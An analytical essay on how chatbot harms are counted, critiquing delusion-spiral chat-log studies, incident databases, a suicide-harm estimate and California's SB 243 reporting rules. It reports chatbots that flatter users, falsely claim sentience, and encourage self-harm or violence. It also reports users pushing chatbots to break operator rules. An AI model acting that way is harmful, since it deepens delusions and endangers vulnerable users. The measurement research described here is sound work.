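Unlike the clinical studies, incident databases and donated transcripts start with a reported harm, and researchers work back to the conversation. These sources can show in detail how things went wrong, but they supply only the numerator of a prevalence figure, because people don't report harmless conversations.

### Chat logs from 19 people

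*Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Dupré, 2026) reported that chatbots frequently reinforced their users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. The study covered 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, but these came from only 19 people.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses 19 chat logs from people recruited in three ways. Some volunteered through a survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026, which the team advertised on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who say that AI harmed them emotionally. Journalists referred a few whose stories they had already investigated. The team left out logs that didn't seem to show delusions, so delusions appear in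 all 19 because of how the logs were selected.

To code the messages, the researchers read samples of the logs and listed recurring behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to be conscious. They cut an initial list of 53 behaviours to 28, choosing them partly for how worrying they were and partly for how common they were in these logs, so some of the high rates result from how the list was chosen. A Gemini 3 model then read each message along with the three before it and scored how well each behaviour fitted, from 0 to 10. For most behaviours, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

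| Behaviour | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Chatbot attributes grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot restates what the user said to show understanding | 36.3% of chatbot messages |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% of chatbot messages |
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot claims that others admire the user | 3.6% of chatbot messages |

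The paper also reports that more than 45% of all messages show "signs of delusions". That figure is much higher than 15.5% because it covers a broader group of behaviours, including a user treating the chatbot as a person and a chatbot exaggerating its abilities. The model was poor at recognising these exaggerations. Its agreement with human raters, corrected for chance, was 0.08, compared with 0.57 across all 28 behaviours.

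For two sensitive behaviours, researchers read every message the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of 133 for violent thoughts, so 38% of the flags for violent thoughts were false alarms. The rates for the other behaviours are based on the model's uncorrected counts.

After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% (about seven cases). After users expressed violent thoughts, it encouraged them in 33.3% of cases and discouraged violence in 16.7%. One passage of the paper gives 17% for encouragement, but this is probably the discouragement figure, used by mistake.

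These percentages are much less precise than the number of messages suggests, because the average participant contributed about 20,600 of them. Even if the correlation between messages from the same user were only 0.1, the formula for effective sample size would reduce the 391,562 messages to about 190 independent ones. The true number is probably even lower, because some people wrote far more than others.

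### From a trait among harmed users to a chance of harm

In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have emotions or otherwise presented itself as sentient. The logs alone can't show whether such claims are dangerous, because that would require a comparison with users who came to no harm.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 100 develop delusions. It has claimed to be sentient to 200,000 of the million, including 90 of the 100:

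| | Developed delusions | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot claimed to be sentient | 90 | 199,910 | 200,000 |
| Chatbot made no such claim | 10 | 799,990 | 800,000 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Although 90% of users with delusions had seen the claim, only 0.045% of users who had seen it, or about 1 in 2,200, developed delusions. Someone who confused the two figures would overstate the danger by a factor of 2,000.

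The claim still looks like a warning sign in this example, because the rate of delusions is 36 times lower among users who never saw it. But that conclusion depends on the second column, which a study of harmed users doesn't have. If the chatbot had made the claim to 900,000 of its million users, the rate of delusions would be 0.01% with or without it. The claim would then be unrelated to delusions, even though 90% of the harmed users had seen it.

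Epidemiologists often solve part of this problem with a case-control study, which compares people who have a condition with similar people who don't. A random 100 users without delusions from the table above would include about 20 who had seen the claim. The odds of having seen it would be 9 to 1 among the cases and 1 to 4 among the controls, which recovers the factor of 36. The study would not reveal the absolute risk, because the researcher chose how many cases and controls to include. Moore and colleagues had no control group, and they warn that their 28 behaviours also occur in conversations without delusions. They ask companies to share records of worrying conversations that did not end in reported harm, which could supply some of the missing comparisons.

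For the same reason, the 15.5% can't be compared with the 0.076% rate of severe reality distortion potential that Anthropic's researchers found in their random sample of Claude.ai conversations.

The logs are better suited to comparing messages. In them, conversations went on more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages at a similar point. This doesn't show that romance kept people talking, because users who were already attached to the chatbot may have been more likely both to flirt and to keep talking.

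Transcripts also preserve sequences of events that a count omits. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who say they went through such episodes. One began by using a chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character. Developers can learn from accounts like these what to look for in their own traffic.

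### RealHarm and the 499 incidents

Incident databases collect cases from many more people, but usually with less detail about each. For *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents from social media, news sites and the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. They kept 68 for which all or much of the conversation was public, then wrote a corrected version of each, making 136 examples.

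The team looked for harm to the organisation running the chatbot and sorted the failures into ten categories. Misinformation was the most common, at over a third of incidents. Replies that didn't follow from the conversation made up about 10%, and cases in which users pushed a chatbot into breaking its operator's rules made up about another 10%. Damage to reputation was the main harm in almost 90% of incidents. The researchers acknowledge that this probably reflects their sources, since failures that reach the news have already caused embarrassment.

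In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined the AI Incident Database with a similar collection, AIAAIC, and picked out 499 incidents involving generative AI, including fake images, audio and video. Two researchers assigned each incident up to two harms from a list of 41 in 12 categories.

The largest category was harm to autonomy, with 178 entries, of which 108 were impersonation or identity theft. Political and economic harm had 106 entries and misinformation had 84. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, often through deepfakes. Most of the incidents harmed people who weren't using the system, such as someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video. A transcript of the request for the video might show what the user wanted, but not what happened to the person in it.

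The counts also mix actual and potential harm. When a report didn't make clear whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst case. For example, one story described a chatbot that persuaded someone to put down their dog, and the coders treated the decision as though it had been wrong.

Self-harm appears only once among the 499 incidents. Li and colleagues explain that the databases define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up over months seldom qualify. They also expect sensational subjects such as deepfakes to attract more reports than secret use of AI at work or school, regardless of how common each is.

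### Different sources, different leading harms

The most frequent categories in these records have little in common with those in Aegis, Nvidia's curated safety dataset:

| Source | What the shares describe | Most frequent categories |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis | Labels other than "Safe" | Needs Caution (22%), criminal planning (19%), hate (13%) |
| Le Jeune and colleagues | Reported failures of text chatbots | Misinformation (over 33%), lost context (about 10%), operational disruption (about 10%) |
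| Li and colleagues | Harms coded in generative AI incidents | Autonomy (22%), political and economic (13%), misinformation (10%) |

The original Aegis taxonomy has no separate category for misinformation or for a chatbot promising a discount that its operator never authorised. Mapping incident records to Aegis would therefore leave many cases under "Other". Impersonation might fit under criminal planning if the user asked for help with fraud, but the Aegis label describes the request, while the incident record describes what happened to the victim.

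Le Jeune and colleagues ran ten moderation systems on their 68 harmful conversations. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 8 of them, and Perspective, a toxicity filter, flagged 7. A prevalence study that relied on either one to count harms would miss nearly nine in ten conversations like these.

A system called LLM Guard caught 52 of the 68 but also flagged 35 of the corrected versions, a false positive rate of 51% (35 of 68). The paper gives the rate as 40%, which is actually the share of LLM Guard's flags that were wrong (35 of 87). When GPT-4o received the whole conversation and descriptions of the ten RealHarm categories, it caught 61 with 5 false alarms. Many of the filters' misses therefore probably occurred because the filters checked for other harms or processed too little of the conversation.

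Online complaints give yet another ranking of risks. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, used a language model to sort Reddit discussions of seven chatbots by type of risk, and found that users most often mentioned problems with accuracy and reliability. Unreliable answers annoy many people, but few make the news, and people building a dataset to train a hate speech filter have little reason to include them.

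### How twelve reports became 10,014 to 110,025 harms

Mengesha and colleagues use incident records to estimate how often chatbots encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in US users who seek support. A language model checks whether each entry in the AI Incident Database fits that description and gives a low and a high estimate of how many harms it describes, because an entry may cover anything from a single death to a pattern affecting thousands. Adding up the estimates gives a range for each year.

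For 2024, the model found two matching entries, each about one suicide, and a harm count of two. For 2025, it found twelve entries and a harm count of 10,014 to 110,025. The twelve consist of:

- six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts
- three reports of safety tests in which chatbots gave harmful replies
- a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI
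- a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts
- an assessment of chatbot personas that seemed designed to promote harms such as self-harm

The last two entries, both documents about general patterns, account for almost the entire total. Judging by the last digits of 10,014, the other ten entries probably added only about 14 harms to a round number. The apparent rise from two harms to at least ten thousand therefore comes from those two documents, and the width of the range comes from a model's guesses about how many cases they imply.

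The researchers call the result a lower bound because the true amount of harm can't be smaller than the amount already recorded. A harm enters a database only if someone notices it, links it to AI, documents it and reports it, and most harms probably don't get that far. This reasoning works for the six individual cases, provided that the reports are accurate, but not for the two large entries, neither of which records 10,000 occasions on which a chatbot failed someone. OpenAI's figure counts users who showed signs of suicidal planning, whatever ChatGPT replied, and the assessment of personas counts chatbots rather than conversations.

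Mengesha and colleagues say that individual counts of this kind are unrepresentative, but they consider the direction of change consistent with their other estimates. Under their own procedure, however, the analyst should abstain if either year has fewer than three matches, so the database can't support a trend here.

A search of the OECD's incident monitor, which collects news stories automatically, returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and stories about general patterns left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025, with a harm count of four. This is a far more defensible lower bound for recorded harm than 10,014, though it gives little information about the true total.

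Their main estimate, which doesn't depend on either database, multiplies OpenAI's rate of 0.15% of weekly users by the estimated number of US chatbot users. This gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They then apply the share of replies that fell short in OpenAI's tests and arrive at 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. On these figures, harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while their share of relevant conversations fell from 60% to 33%.

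The figure of 4 million is probably much too high because OpenAI's tests use deliberately difficult conversations. The fall in the rate is more credible because an equally large error in both years cancels out of the comparison. The fall would still be misleading if ChatGPT had improved faster on the difficult tests than in ordinary use, or if other companies' chatbots had not improved as much.

### How counts rise when harm does not

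The number of entries in an incident database depends on more than the number of harms:

entries = harms × chance that a harm is reported × average entries per reported harm

Suppose chatbots cause 1,000 serious harms in each of two years. In the first year, journalists report 1% of them, and an incident database adds one entry per reported case, for a total of 10. In the second year, a lawsuit draws attention to the subject, journalists report 4%, and follow-up stories raise the average to two entries per case. The database adds 80 entries that year, eight times as many, although the amount of harm is the same.

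The OECD monitor can count one event more than once because it groups only articles that appear within four days of one another. A story about a lawsuit filed months after a death can therefore become a new incident. Mengesha and colleagues found that most of the monitor's matching entries on self-harm were about physical self-harm, the lawsuits that followed, or how chatbots respond to the subject in general.

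The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit reports and on editors to review them, which reduces duplicates but makes the count depend on a small group. 123 named contributors supplied 4,932 (84%) of its 5,866 submissions. Most say they submit articles they happen to read. If a few of them took an interest in chatbots and suicide, or lost interest, the number of entries could change noticeably.

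Both databases are skewed towards sudden, dramatic events with English-speaking victims who are willing to talk. They are likely to include a teenager's death after months of conversations with a chatbot, but probably not a biased credit-scoring system that slightly raises costs for thousands of people in a country with little press coverage.

### What California will count

Mandatory reporting could reduce the dependence on news coverage. From 1 July 2027, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) will require operators of companion chatbots, which it defines as systems capable of meeting a user's social needs, to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. The data from these reports will be public, unlike the serious-incident reports that companies must send to authorities under the EU's AI Act.

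The only number the law requires operators to report is how many times they issued a notification referring a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. Operators must also describe their procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing chatbots from encouraging them. Because the report "shall include only the information listed", it cannot give the number of users or conversations, which would be needed to turn the count into a rate.

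Suppose one operator with 10 million users reports 20,000 notifications, and another with 1 million users reports 10,000. The second issued five times as many notifications per user. A reader could look up user counts elsewhere, but companies often publish worldwide totals, and the law doesn't specify whether the notifications are only those shown to Californians.

The number of notifications also measures how often a safeguard operated, not how often users were at risk. One person could receive twenty notifications in an evening. An operator would report more notifications if it improved its detection, and one whose system missed most suicidal messages might look safer because it would report few. The law requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but not to report the result.

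An earlier draft would have produced more informative figures by requiring operators to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts in users and how often a chatbot raised the subject itself, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The draft also required regular independent audits, which could have tested whether operators were detecting such messages reliably. California has since expanded its protections for children with a second law. Eichen and Leong (2026) write in *Adam's Law* that it requires operators either to determine every user's age or to apply the protections for minors to everyone. Age checks could eventually let operators report separate figures for teenagers, but calculating rates would also require the number of teenage users.
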